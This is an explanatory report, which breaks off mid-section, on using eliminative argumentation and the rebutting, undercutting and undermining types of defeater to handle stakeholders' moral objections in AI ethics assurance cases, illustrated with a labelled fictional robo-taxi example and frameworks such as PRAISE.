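# Treating stakeholders' moral objections as defeaters in eliminative argumentation

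## Assurance arguments, defeaters and the example used throughout

Eliminative argumentation is a method from safety engineering for deciding how much confidence to place in a claim about a system, such as "the system is safe". Engineers write down every reason they can find to doubt the claim, called defeaters, and then try to show that each one is false. The method goes back to Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein's *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012).

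Makers of AI systems sometimes have to defend ethical claims too. A driverless car trades its passenger's time against the safety of people on the pavement, and its maker may want to claim that this trade-off is ethically acceptable. Some of the people affected will object on moral grounds. Their objections look like defeaters because they are reasons to doubt the claim, but no published work seems to show whether eliminative argumentation can handle them. Answering that question requires assurance engineering, argumentation theory and moral philosophy, along with some inferences that none of the three supplies.

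### What an assurance case contains

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. Goodenough and colleagues compare it to a court case. A prosecutor must present evidence, such as fingerprints and witnesses, and explain why it implicates the defendant. An engineer must likewise present test results and explain why they are relevant to safety.

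The claims in such a case are statements that are either true or false, and the top claim is the one the whole case supports. Evidence is data, such as test results, logs or the minutes of a design review. An inference rule is a generalisation, true under most conditions, that justifies the step from evidence to claim or from one claim to another. In the smallest example that Goodenough and colleagues give, the top claim is that the system is safe. Two lower claims support it, that the engineers have eliminated hazard A and that they have eliminated hazard B, and each has its own evidence. Each arrow in the diagram, read downwards, means "because". The rule behind the top arrow usually stays unwritten, but it is something like "if all hazards have been eliminated, a system is safe". A case that relies on this rule can fail even though all its evidence is good, because both lower claims can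 be true while a hazard C that nobody thought of makes the system dangerous.

Most assurance cases argue in one direction, from evidence up to the top claim. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, call this a positive argument. They warn that the people who judge whether each step is sound are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what fits a belief they already hold. To counter this, they propose sceptical debate, with the doubts recorded in the case itself. An engineer may attach a doubt as vague as "I think there's something missing here" to any part of the diagram. Someone later dismisses it or sharpens it into a specific counter-claim, with its own argument and evidence. Until someone shows that the doubt is false, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to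 the top claim.

Bloomfield and colleagues treat defeaters mainly as a commentary on a positive argument. In eliminative argumentation, which they describe as a contrary approach that some engineers favour, the argument itself is made up of defeaters, and engineers support the top claim by refuting all the reasons why it could be false.

### Bacon, Pollock and the search for doubts

The principle goes back to Francis Bacon, who complained in the *Novum Organum* (1620) that the human intellect is always more moved by affirmatives than by negatives (passage reproduced in the James Lind Library's *Francis Bacon's comments on the power of negative observations*). His alternative was eliminative induction, in which a hypothesis gains support as people identify and remove reasons for doubting it. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen developed the idea in the twentieth century. Goodenough (2015), in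 *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, accordingly defines confidence as "absence of doubt".

In eliminative argumentation, a successful test is valuable only for the doubt it removes. If the doubt is that a system cannot get through 15,000 tests without failing, 15,000 successes remove it. According to Goodenough and colleagues, another 15,000 add nothing, because that doubt is already gone. Confidence grows with the number of doubts removed, though how to count them is a separate problem.

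Eliminative induction gives no instructions for finding the doubts. For that the three engineers turned to the theory of defeasible reasoning, which is reasoning that supports its conclusion well and can still collapse when new information arrives. They write the general form as:

*if E, then (usually) C, unless R, S, T, …*

Here E is the evidence, C is the claim, and R, S and T are the defeaters. The dots are part of the formula because nobody can complete the list of exceptions, just as nobody can be sure of having listed every hazard. In a later paper, *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein admit that most people find this disturbing at first. They answer that every safety case is open to revision anyway, and that in practice engineers stop when no further doubt seems credible.

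Prakken and Horty, in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*, trace the idea of a defeater to law and ethics. The moral philosopher W. D. Ross wrote in 1930 of moral rules that hold only prima facie, meaning that they have exceptions. In 1949 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that an otherwise binding contract can fail because of some defeating condition. Roderick Chisholm carried the idea into the theory of knowledge in 1957, John Pollock developed it there from 1970 onwards, and researchers in artificial intelligence took it up in the 1980s. Using defeaters for moral objections therefore partly returns the idea to its origins, but engineers have added a requirement that Ross did not have, that somebody should show each defeater to be false.

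Pollock's main contribution was to see that an argument can be defeated in more than one way. Something looks red to you, so you conclude that it is red. You then learn that a red lamp is shining on it. Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, explains that the lamp is no reason to think the thing is some other colour, because red things look red in red light too. But you can no longer infer its colour from how it looks. Pollock called the fact about the lamp an undercutting defeater, and called a reason for denying the conclusion itself a rebutting defeater. He held that there were no other kinds.

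*An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments* (Prakken, 2010) added a third kind, the undermining defeater, which attacks a premise. Prakken credits the idea to two 1993 works, one by Gerard Vreeswijk and one by Elvang-Gøransson and colleagues. It reflects Vreeswijk's distinction between sound reasoning on an uncertain basis and risky reasoning on a solid one. Assurance cases generally have both problems at once, since tests can be faulty and even a good test may not be enough to show that a system is safe, so it is unsurprising that Goodenough and colleagues adopted all three kinds.

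### The three types of defeater

They explain the types with an example from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958). Harry was born in Bermuda, so presumably he is a British subject. According to Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, the rule behind this step is that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. Toulmin mentioned two possible exceptions, that Harry's parents were aliens and that Harry had become a naturalised American, and classed both as "rebuttal". Goodenough and colleagues replace subjecthood with citizenship and sort the exceptions by the part of the argument each attacks.

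A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim does not follow from its premises, even if they are true. An undermining defeater is a reason to think that a premise or a piece of evidence is false or unreliable.

| Type | Target | In Harry's case | If it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Harry renounced British citizenship | Harry is not British |
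| Undercutting | The inference rule | Both parents were foreigners, not legally settled in Bermuda, when Harry was born | Birth in Bermuda did not make Harry British, who may be British for another reason |
| Undermining | The premise or evidence | Harry was born in London | The argument has lost its premise, and Harry may still be British |

The undercutting defeater is the easiest to misread. If Harry's parents were American visitors, the rule about people born in Bermuda does not cover him, but he could still be British, since he may have lived in the United Kingdom long enough to apply for citizenship and get it. Goodenough and colleagues still count the argument as defeated, because they ask whether this argument, from this premise, gives good reason to call Harry British. Any one of the three defeaters removes that reason.

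Pollock and the engineers define "rebutting defeater" differently. For Pollock, it is *a reason* to deny the conclusion. If Jones says that it is raining and Smith says that it is not, Smith's statement is a reason to deny that it is raining, though it may turn out to be a bad one. Goodenough and colleagues use a stricter definition, on which a rebutting defeater, if true, makes the claim necessarily false, as renouncing citizenship does. The difference hardly matters for a keypad or a braking system, where a confirmed fault normally contradicts the claim outright. It matters much more for moral objections, because a consideration can count against a decision without proving the decision wrong. Pollock's wider sense is safer for such objections, so this report uses it from here on.

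In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein analyse a full-size engineering case, the claim that the key markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. The claim would be rebutted if experts found an ambiguity in the design, or if users made errors because they misread a key. The engineers have evidence against both, a design review that found no ambiguities and logs that show no such errors. This evidence can itself be doubted, since the experts may have reviewed an old version of the design, or the logs may be inaccurate. The inference rules can also be doubted, since a review proves little if the reviewers worked badly, and clean logs prove little if there were too few trials or if the users or conditions were not typical. Goodenough and colleagues treat the doubts about both pieces of evidence, about the review process and about the number of trials as removed.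 The doubts about untypical users and conditions remain open.

The method has also been used in industry. BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for products whose failure can be dangerous, used eliminative induction for its 2018 certification. Auditors had accepted all the cases it prepared with older techniques in six earlier years, but the company says the newer technique seems to produce a more honest case because it lets people doubt an argument's structure as well as its evidence.

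### A robo-taxi service and four objections

Diemert observes in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* that safety-critical systems increasingly depend on AI, and that the need for assurance grows with that dependence. Driverless taxis are a convenient example because their trade-offs affect people who never ordered a ride. The case below is fictional and all its figures are invented.

A company operates a fleet of robo-taxis in a city. The vehicles follow a trade-off rule, which is a rule an AI system uses to settle conflicts between its goals. This one trades journey time against caution near pedestrians, where more caution means driving more slowly wherever somebody might step into the road. The operator forecasts that the service will reduce serious injuries in the city from 20 a year to 12.

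In one district, however, serious injuries will rise from 2 a year to 3, while in the rest of the city they will fall from 18 to 9. The taxis drive through this district, but the 50,000 people who live there cannot use the service. A speed cap in the district, which the operator has not introduced, would bring its figure back to 2 and the city's total to 11, but would add three minutes to each trip.

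| Serious injuries a year (invented figures) | Before the service | Current rule | With the speed cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The district | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Rest of the city | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Whole city | 20 | 12 | 11 |

The numbers are small to make the arithmetic easy to follow, and they represent long-run averages. On a real road network, a rise from 2 injuries to 3 in a single year could easily be due to chance.

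The operator writes an assurance case. Its top claim is that the trade-off rule is ethically acceptable, which no one can test until "ethically acceptable" is defined. The evidence is the forecast. The inference rule, which the operator might well leave unwritten, is that a trade-off rule is acceptable if it lowers the total number of serious injuries. In the form above, this becomes "If the total falls, then (usually) the rule is acceptable, unless…" People in the city complete the "unless" clause with four objections.

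- O1: The forecast rests on data with few wheelchair users in it.
- O2: A lower total does not show that the distribution of injuries is acceptable.
- O3: It is wrong to put extra risk on people who gain nothing from it.
- O4: The operator had no right to decide this for the residents.

O1 is similar to the worry about untypical users in the keypad case. The operator can test it by collecting data on more wheelchair users and running the forecast again. Even if the figures hold exactly and everyone in the district believes them, a resident who raised O3 has no reason to withdraw it. The resident never disputed that injuries would rise from 2 to 3, and objects to the rise because of who bears it.

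Safety engineering also involves value judgements. The keypad case contains the claim that the likelihood of pressing several keys at once is "acceptably low", and engineers cannot determine what is acceptable from log files. They can, however, fix a threshold and then measure against it. In an example from Goodenough's slides, a system counts as acceptably reliable if its probability of failing when called upon is below 0.001, with 99% statistical certainty. Once the threshold is fixed, the remaining doubts can be investigated. The operator could likewise stipulate that any taxi rule that lowers the city's total is acceptable, but O2 and O3 are objections to that very stipulation.

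Finding out a fact usually settles a safety doubt, but a moral objection may remain even when all the facts are known. Can someone then still eliminate the objection by arguing that it is false, or can the operator only overrule it, keeping the rule even though the objection remains a reason against it?

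## What a claim of ethical acceptability asserts

Whether an objection succeeds depends on what the operator has claimed, because an objection can only defeat a particular claim. *Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, reported that the program wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. A rejoinder argued that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. These findings can both be true. "COMPAS is fair" could mean that the program's errors fall equally on the two groups, or that a score means the same for both. ProPublica's finding defeats the first claim but has no bearing on the second.

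*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) explains that common patterns of argument, such as the argument from consequences, each come with their own critical questions, so choosing an argument also means choosing which objections to answer. Engineers reduce the room for doubt by making the top claim specific. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends naming, among other things, the versions of the system and its models, where the system operates, who has authority over it and what counts as acceptable risk. In *Ethical Assurance*, Burr and Leslie (2021) apply the same approach to ethical claims. They reject "This decision support tool is fair" as a top claim because it only makes people ask which notion of fairness the team means. A better claim would name the tool, its users, the setting and the ethical goal, and define that goal.

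For the robo-taxis, most of this is easy to supply, but "ethically acceptable" could mean at least four things:

- (a) The system meets a list of ethical requirements.
- (b) No affected person could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it.
- (c) The affected people agreed, in a fair procedure, to how it distributes benefits and risks.
- (d) The trade-off is right, all things considered.

Published frameworks state (a) and (b) outright and come close to stating (c). None of those discussed below uses (d) as its top claim, although most residents would probably take a claim of ethical acceptability to mean (d).

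### Meeting a list of requirements

Claim (a) is the top claim in E-LENS, a platform that Zhou and Chen (2025) built for assuring the ethics of AI systems. They derive the requirements much as safety engineers do. The team starts from a loss that stakeholders would not accept, such as users being unable to get an explanation of a decision. It then works out which actions of the system could lead to that loss, what could cause those actions and which design would prevent them. For example, the system might give a wrong explanation because the developers chose the wrong explanation method. The resulting requirements include documenting the method and showing how faithfully each explanation reflects the factors that influenced the output. Each requirement has its own check, such as a demonstration or a test.

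Zhou and Chen concentrate on transparency, fairness, accountability and privacy. The system's supplier answers questions on each principle, ethics validators comment, and the supplier tries again until the validators and the regulator are satisfied. The public may read the finished case but is not included in the model of stakeholders and their goals. In their example, a system that shortlists job applicants, the model seems to exclude the applicants, since it defines "AI users" as people who rely on the system for their own decisions.

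A claim of this sort suits eliminative argumentation because each requirement is about as definite as the claim about the keypad, and engineers can look for reasons to think the system fails it. But someone has to choose the requirements, and an objection to that choice does not count against the claim that the system meets them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a "normative" type of argument, which justifies such choices by pointing to accepted practice, policy or precedent. An argument of this type will satisfy an auditor, but not someone who thinks accepted practice is wrong.

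### The justice argument in PRAISE

The fullest treatment of claim (b) is PRAISE, a template for ethics assurance cases developed at the University of York and presented in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022). PRAISE defines the use of a system in a particular setting as ethically acceptable if none of the people it affects could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it there. This definition comes from the social contract tradition, particularly the work of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. A footnote explains that "reasonably reject" is normative. Anyone can object to any decision, so the test is whether it would be reasonable to object.

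The template uses four principles from medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (doing no unjustified harm), respect for human autonomy, and justice. A fifth principle, transparency, supports the others. Justice has priority because the top claim rests directly on the claim that the system distributes benefits, risks and constraints on autonomy equitably. An equitable distribution here is one that takes account of existing injustices between groups.

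The argument begins with three matrices, which are tables showing how each group is affected. The first lists the benefits to each group, the second the risks that remain after the engineers have done what they can, and the third the constraints on people's autonomy, for example where they cannot give informed consent or stop a vehicle that malfunctions. Porter and colleagues illustrate these steps with their own imagined robo-taxi service, but the steps also fit the operator's service. The first matrix would list better mobility for its passengers and nine fewer serious injuries a year for people in the rest of the city. The second would list one more injury a year for the people of the district, and the third would record that nobody asked for their consent.

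The next step is to remove problematic combinations of roles, an idea from Sven Ove Hansson's work on ethical risk analysis. Porter and colleagues give three rules:

- No group may bear only risk.
- No group that bears risk and receives only a minimal benefit may go without compensation.
- No group that bears risk may have its autonomy unduly constrained.

If the team cannot remove such a combination by changing the system, its use or its surroundings, the working assumption is that deploying the system would be unacceptable. The district seems to break the first rule. The operator might reply that the district's residents also walk in the rest of the city, where injuries fall from 18 to 9. The second rule would then apply to them instead of the first, and the operator would owe them a larger benefit or some compensation. The speed cap would be a more direct remedy, because it removes the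 extra risk.

The team then checks whether the system entrenches existing inequalities. In Porter and colleagues' example, robo-taxis might make travel easier for their users while low-income residents have to go further to find affordable transport. The operator would need to find out why people in the district cannot use the service, and whether they were already worse off than the rest of the city.

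The last step is reflective equilibrium, a procedure Porter and colleagues adapt from the philosopher John Rawls. Specialists from several disciplines meet the affected groups or their trusted representatives. They work back and forth between their intuitive judgements, ethical principles, and technical, financial or legal facts, and propose changes to the distribution. The procedure ends when everyone can endorse the distribution without an unpalatable compromise. In the example, agreement might depend on the council publishing air-quality data and reviewing the service if the air gets worse, on changes to the streets for vulnerable pedestrians, and on retraining for taxi drivers who lose their work.

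Rawls would have the participants reason as if they did not know their own place in society. Porter and colleagues think it is more practical to hold everyone to the shared aim of reaching a conclusion that they could justify to all those affected. They want the most vulnerable groups to be adequately represented, and an independent party, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion on that aim.

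### Reasonable rejection and actual agreement

This last step fits poorly with the definition because the procedure ends only when the participants actually agree. Under the definition, actual objections do not decide whether a system is acceptable, since people may object unreasonably or stay silent when they have good reason to object.

Suppose the district's representatives refuse to endorse the current rule. If their refusal settles the matter, the operator is now defending claim (c) instead of claim (b). If it does not, someone must judge whether the refusal is reasonable, and PRAISE does not assign that job to anyone. The ethicist guides the discussion but has no power to settle it. Porter and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty when they warn that powerful parties may keep rejecting any distribution that does not favour them. They explain what follows if a problematic combination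 of roles cannot be removed, but not what follows if the parties fail to agree.

One repair is to treat agreement as evidence for claim (b). If well-informed people with different interests all accept a distribution, that is some reason to think that nobody could reasonably reject it. This reading fits their description of the whole justice argument as giving defeasible reasons for its conclusion. But the evidence can fail. The representatives may not have spoken for the other residents, they may have settled because they expected to lose anyway, or the operator may never have told them that a speed cap was possible. A refusal would likewise be evidence against (b), and its strength would depend on the reasons for it.

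Claim (c) makes the agreement itself decisive. Burr and Leslie come close to it in an example where developers must choose between technical definitions of fairness. The developers defend their choice by saying that a representative group of stakeholders and experts made it through deliberative dialogue. Anyone who relies on (c) doesn't need a theory of what people could reasonably reject, but must still say what makes a procedure fair.

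### The Dora case study

*Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) reports the first attempt to apply PRAISE to a real system, a voice agent called Dora made by Ufonia. Dora telephones patients for routine clinical conversations, most often after cataract surgery. Twelve NHS trusts had commissioned it. In a review of 1,015 consecutive calls, 742 patients answered and completed the call, and 445 of them no longer needed an appointment with a clinician.

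The authors, from the University of York and Ufonia, worked through the template among themselves in four workshops. They planned to include patient representatives, frontline clinicians, managers and regulators later. For patients' opinions, they used an earlier study in which 170 patients, with an average age of 76, gave Dora a median score of 9 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it.

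The most unexpected findings concerned clinicians. Dora might relieve them of repetitive calls but leave them with only the difficult cases, which might exhaust them faster. Trainees might lose the practice that routine calls provide. Individual clinicians had little say in whether their hospital used Dora, yet they might be blamed for its mistakes. The workshops also identified patients whom Dora might serve badly, including people whose first language is not English and people uncomfortable on the telephone.

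Some patients cannot use Dora, so they are in a similar position to the people of the district. They may still benefit indirectly. On one cataract pathway, the average time to follow-up fell from six weeks to a target of three to four because clinicians had more time. PRAISE makes this kind of benefit visible but does not settle whether it is large enough.

The team found no clear case of a problematic combination of roles, provided that the limits on patients' and clinicians' autonomy were not "undue". It left open whether the limits on clinicians were undue. It suggested that the limits on patients were perhaps acceptable, since people in the health service can often opt out of a treatment pathway without having opted in. This argument appeals to existing practice, which a patient could also object to.

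The team therefore anticipated the study's objections on other people's behalf. It mostly responded by proposing changes, such as giving patients the choice of a human caller or a number to ring if they were worried. Hospitals could also make clear who is responsible when Dora is involved in a decision, and give clinicians more support. These proposals are sensible, but the study did not test whether they would satisfy anyone who had actually objected. The team also had no common scale for comparing, for example, a patient's better health with a clinician's loss of control. It concluded that many structural factors might have to change before nobody could reasonably object to Dora. The first real trial of PRAISE produced a useful list of problems but did not establish its top claim about Dora, which was already in routine use.

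### Is it a strength that ethical cases stay open?

Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA) is a more general framework than PRAISE. It has an open-source tool, the *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, from the Alan Turing Institute and the University of York. *Fair by design* applies TEA to software that predicts which people with type 2 diabetes are at high risk of developing high blood pressure. The top claim is that the software is fair. A narrower claim below it is that the software does not discriminate against patients, and a still narrower one is that it does not discriminate against marginalised groups of patients. The lowest claim is supported by evidence, such as records of meetings that show who helped to design the software, or the software's results on a chosen statistical measure. The structure lets stakeholders challenge the evidence, but each narrower claim omits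 part of the claim above it. For example, software that treats all patients alike may still be unfair to clinicians who lose their skills by relying on it.

Burr and Leslie, whose earlier work TEA builds on, go further and expect stakeholders to challenge the goal itself, since they may legitimately dispute whether it is acceptable or how much weight it should have. An ethical case is therefore always defeasible, which they call "a feature (and not a bug)". Defeasibility gives developers a reason to involve the people affected, encourages them to build the case in phases as they learn more, and keeps different ideas of a desirable future open to discussion. They add that many technologies have social effects that nobody can see until deployment, so using a method that ignored this uncertainty would show a lack of humility.

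These are good reasons to keep a case open to revision, but openness helps only if someone makes use of it. Burr and Leslie discuss the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force aircraft lost in Afghanistan in 2006. Its safety case was as defeasible as any other, but an independent review found that it "missed the key dangers" and that writing it had become a tick-box exercise. Burr and Leslie attribute much of this to the culture of the organisation that produced the case. If they are right, defeasibility is a strength only where people can read a case, have the time and knowledge to challenge it, and can get something changed when they succeed. The same condition applies to their argument that an open structure protects against "ethics washing", the use of ethical language to cover up bad practice. They also accept that there is no conclusive evidence that assurance cases improve outcomes.

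Permanent openness poses a further difficulty for eliminative argumentation, which treats every open doubt as missing confidence. Under Bloomfield and colleagues' rule, a single open doubt leaves the claim unsupported. A resident may think that the operator gives too much weight to journey time, and more data may not change the resident's mind. If such a challenge is legitimate and nobody can show that it is false, the top claim never becomes supported. The operator would then need a rule for when it may deploy the taxis anyway, which Burr and Leslie's argument does not provide.

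### Two objections, four claims

Suppose it is wrong to put extra risk on people who gain nothing from it (O3), and the operator had no right to decide this for the residents (O4). The consequences differ for each of the four claims.

| Claim | O3: extra risk without benefit | O4: no right to decide |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Meets the list | Irrelevant, unless the list limits who may bear risk | Irrelevant, unless the list requires consent |
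| (b) Nobody could reasonably reject it | Defeater | Defeater, if people may reject a decision because of who made it |
| (c) The affected people agreed | Irrelevant | Defeater |
| (d) The trade-off is right | Defeater, but other reasons may outweigh it | Irrelevant to the trade-off itself |

What counts as evidence against claim (a) depends on the list of requirements. The operator might adopt the four principles of E-LENS and define fairness as detecting pedestrians equally well whatever their age or skin colour. The taxis could meet every requirement on that list while injuries in the district rose from 2 to 3. If the operator added the PRAISE rule that no group may bear only risk, O3 would become evidence that the system fails a requirement.

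O3 bears most directly on claim (b), since the PRAISE rule is almost the same idea. O4 also counts against (b) if the lack of a right to decide is a reasonable ground for rejecting a decision. PRAISE gives this some support, because its autonomy argument includes informed consent. But it also allows trusted regulators to consent for people who cannot feasibly be asked, so O4 would be weaker if a regulator had approved the rule on the residents' behalf.

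Claim (c) is that the residents agreed to the risk. They might have knowingly accepted the extra injury, perhaps out of concern for the rest of the city. Even if it was wrong to put the risk on them, that would not show that they had refused it. O4 does contradict (c), because if the operator decided for the residents, they did not decide for themselves.

The positions are reversed for claim (d). O3 is a defeater in Pollock's wider sense because it is a reason against the trade-off, though eight fewer injuries a year across the city might outweigh it. O4 does not bear on the trade-off. Similarly, a patient whose surgeon operated without asking can object to the surgeon's conduct even if the operation was the best choice. O4 would count against (d) only if (d) covered the operator's act of imposing the rule as well as the rule itself.

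An operator who claimed only (a) could therefore truthfully report that neither objection was a defeater. Residents who saw "ethically acceptable" on the cover would probably take it to mean (b) or (d), so the operator should state the intended meaning in the top claim.

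## Moral objections as rebutting, undercutting and undermining defeaters

Pollock's defeaters are reasons against believing something, whereas a moral objection is usually a reason against doing something. The red lamp, for instance, is a reason to stop inferring that the thing is red. The resident who raises O3 wants the operator to change the trade-off rule and may not care what anybody believes about it. To enter O3 in an assurance case, an engineer must therefore first turn it into a reason to doubt a claim.

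### From reasons not to act to reasons to doubt

Pollock never took this step. Prakken and Horty note that his later work on rational decision-making did not use his theory of arguments. In *The Logic of Reasons*, Nair and Horty (2014) describe three views of how reasons for belief relate to reasons for action. On the first, a reason for belief is really a reason for the act of drawing a conclusion. On the second, a reason for action is really a reason for belief, so your promise to meet Emma for lunch is a reason to meet her because it supports the proposition that you ought to meet her. On the third, the two kinds of reason are distinct but behave in strikingly similar ways.

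Engineers can work with the view that a reason for action supports a proposition, because the claims in an assurance case are propositions. Argumentation theorists often treat reasons for action this way without comment. Prakken (2017), in *Argument*, imagines someone who accepts that lower taxes raise productivity and that higher productivity is good, and concludes that taxes should be cut. The conclusion fails if lower taxes also increase inequality, inequality is bad and equality matters more than productivity. Prakken treats the point about inequality, which is a reason against cutting taxes, as a reason against accepting the statement that taxes should be cut.

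The philosophers Kearns and Star go further, holding that a reason to do something simply is evidence that one ought to do it. Star states this as an equivalence, so that every reason is evidence and all such evidence is a reason. Critics doubt that all such evidence is a reason. If a reliable friend advises you to sell your car, the advice is evidence that you ought to sell it, but the reason to sell is presumably the rust your friend has noticed. An assurance case needs only the weaker claim that a reason against an act is some evidence against the claim that the act is acceptable.

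The translation also needs a premise that people rarely say aloud. The resident who raises O3 believes that the rule puts extra risk on people in the district, that they gain nothing from it, and that this wrongs them. To get from there to the top claim, the resident must add:

*If the rule wrongs people in this way, then the claim that it is ethically acceptable is false.*

How strong this linking premise can be depends on what the operator has claimed. Under claim (b), that nobody could reasonably reject the decision, the PRAISE rule that no group may bear only risk provides the premise almost word for word. Under claim (d), that the trade-off is right all things considered, the premise is too strong, because a trade-off can wrong somebody and still be the best one available. It would then need the engineers' qualifier, "usually". Some objections support only the weaker conclusion that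 the operator's argument leaves the claim unsupported.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) presents a scheme for documenting the defeaters in safety cases, and the linking premise fits naturally into it. A card records the rationale for including or dismissing a defeater, along with the underlying assumption, which is a premise that somebody used to interpret the evidence or to judge how plausible the defeater is. The examples are technical, such as a belief that the data are representative, but a moral premise has the same function. If the card includes the moral premise, a reviewer can see whether the operator disputes the facts about the district or the moral conclusion that the residents draw from them.

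Moral particularists would resist writing such a premise down, because they hold that moral judgement does not depend on general principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, they read "that is stealing, and therefore you should not do it" as a statement of what makes the act wrong rather than an inference. A resident could read O3 the same way. But the linking premise need only cover this rule in this city, without implying that every unrewarded risk is wrong. Even a particularist can tell the operator which feature of the case makes the rule unacceptable.

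### The data, the inference and the unfair risk

An objection can target the operator's evidence (the forecast that injuries will fall from 20 to 12), the inference rule (that a trade-off rule is acceptable if it lowers the total) or the top claim. Below, the top claim is (b) unless another is named.

O1 targets the evidence. The forecast rests on data that include few wheelchair users, so its figures may be wrong. Goodenough and colleagues give undermining defeaters the form "M, so premise E is false", which is slightly too strong here, because a forecast from poor data can be right by luck. The objection succeeds if the forecast is unreliable. Their doubts about a software test are similar. The method of judging success may be faulty, or the results may belong to a different version of the program. Engineers remove such doubts by checking the method or the records. Better data on wheelchair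 users would answer O1.

Suppose those data raise the forecast from 12 injuries a year to 15. O1 was then correct, but the total still falls from 20, and the operator can repair the argument by changing the figure. However, if the three additional injuries are all to wheelchair users, the answer to O1 gives grounds for a new objection about fairness.

O2 targets the inference rule. A total of 12 could consist of 3 injuries in the district and 9 elsewhere, as in the forecast, or of 11 in the district and 1 elsewhere. Under the operator's inference rule, both are equally acceptable. Someone who raises O2 need only think that the total cannot show that the actual distribution is good, not that the distribution is bad. This fits Goodenough and colleagues' account of undercutting defeaters: if O2 is true, the claim can still be true or false. More data about the total will not answer O2. The operator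 has to either add a premise about distribution and defend it, perhaps by working through the PRAISE matrices, or argue that distribution does not matter, as a utilitarian concerned only with total harm would.

O3 is a rebutting defeater because, together with its linking premise, it is an argument against the top claim itself. It concludes that the rule is unacceptable, whatever reasons the operator had for thinking otherwise. The operator could answer it by showing that one of its premises is false. Perhaps the residents do gain, because they also walk in the rest of the city, or perhaps it is sometimes permissible to impose a small risk on people who do not benefit. If neither reply works, the operator has to change something, and the obvious modification is the speed cap. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes the same choice for safety doubts. The team must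 either refute a defeater or sustain it and modify the argument or the system.

| Objection | Target | Type and form | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | The evidence | Undermining: the data are poor, so the forecast is unreliable | Better data and a new forecast |
| O2 | The inference rule | Undercutting: the total leaves out distribution, so the claim may be true or false | A premise about distribution, with a defence of it |
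| O3 | The top claim | Rebutting: the rule wrongs people in the district, so it is unacceptable | Proof that a premise is false, or a change to the rule |

If the operator claims (d) instead, O3 is a weaker sort of rebutting defeater, a pro tanto reason. Such a reason counts for or against an act even when other reasons outweigh it. For example, breaking a promise usually makes an act worse, even if the act is also kind and right on balance.

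Schroeder (2008), in *holism, weight, and undercutting*, infers from Ross's view of such reasons that a statement about what a person ought to do resembles "all swans are white", which no incomplete description of the world can guarantee. This is because what a person ought to do depends on the balance of all the person's reasons. Claim (d) is such a statement, so O3 alone cannot refute it, nor can eight fewer injuries a year alone establish it.

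The translation from action to belief also leaves out the force that a moral reason keeps after it has been outweighed. Suppose the operator has weighed every reason correctly and the rule is right on balance. Anyone who knows this has no grounds to doubt claim (d), but the extra injury in the district is as much a reason against the rule as it was before. Bagnoli (2015), in *Normative Defeaters*, makes the general point that a moral duty remains significant when another duty defeats it. By contrast, a suspected fault in a braking system is no longer a reason against using the system once tests have ruled the fault out.

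### A test for the type

People who object do not sort their complaints into types, and a small change of wording can move a complaint from one type to another. The same resident might say any of the following about the same extra injury:

- "It is wrong to put extra risk on us when we gain nothing." This is a rebutting defeater, aimed at the claim.
- "A lower total for the city does not justify extra risk for people who gain nothing." This is an undercutting defeater, aimed at the inference rule.
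- "You say that the rule treats every district fairly, and it doesn't." This is an undermining defeater, provided that the operator's case contains that premise.

The type of defeater depends on what happens to the argument if the objection is true exactly as worded. The defeater is rebutting if the claim is then false or there is a reason to think it false. It is undercutting if every premise still stands but the premises no longer support the claim. It is undermining if the argument loses a premise or can no longer rely on one.

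Some complaints meet more than one of these conditions. Goodenough and colleagues insist that each defeater belongs to exactly one type, so such a complaint must contain several defeaters. The engineer should record them separately, because each needs a different answer. For example, if the operator adds a good argument about distribution, the inference no longer rests on the total alone, but the resident may still think that the rule is wrong.

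The type of defeater also depends on how the operator has worded the argument. If the evidence reads "injuries will fall to 12", O1 undermines it. If it reads "our forecast is 12", the statement is true even if the data are poor, and O1 instead undercuts the inference from the forecast to what will happen on the streets. The keypad analysis likewise treats untypical users as an undercutting defeater, because the logs may be accurate but still be weak evidence.

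The chapter *Argument Attack, Rebuttal, Refutation and Defeat* (2013) concludes that people do not use terms such as "rebuttal", "defeater" and "objection" precisely or consistently enough for the distinctions to guide anyone in attacking an argument. That is a good reason not to argue for long about a label, but the type of objection still indicates what sort of answer would be relevant and can affect who wins. In Prakken's formal system, a rebutting attack fails against a stronger argument, while an undercutting attack succeeds whatever the relative strengths. An operator confident of having the stronger reasons would therefore prefer to record objections as rebutting, so the people who raised them should be able to check the wording.

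### Disablers, exclusionary reasons and defaults

Moral philosophers have their own accounts of how one consideration can stop another from counting, and these only partly match the engineers' types.

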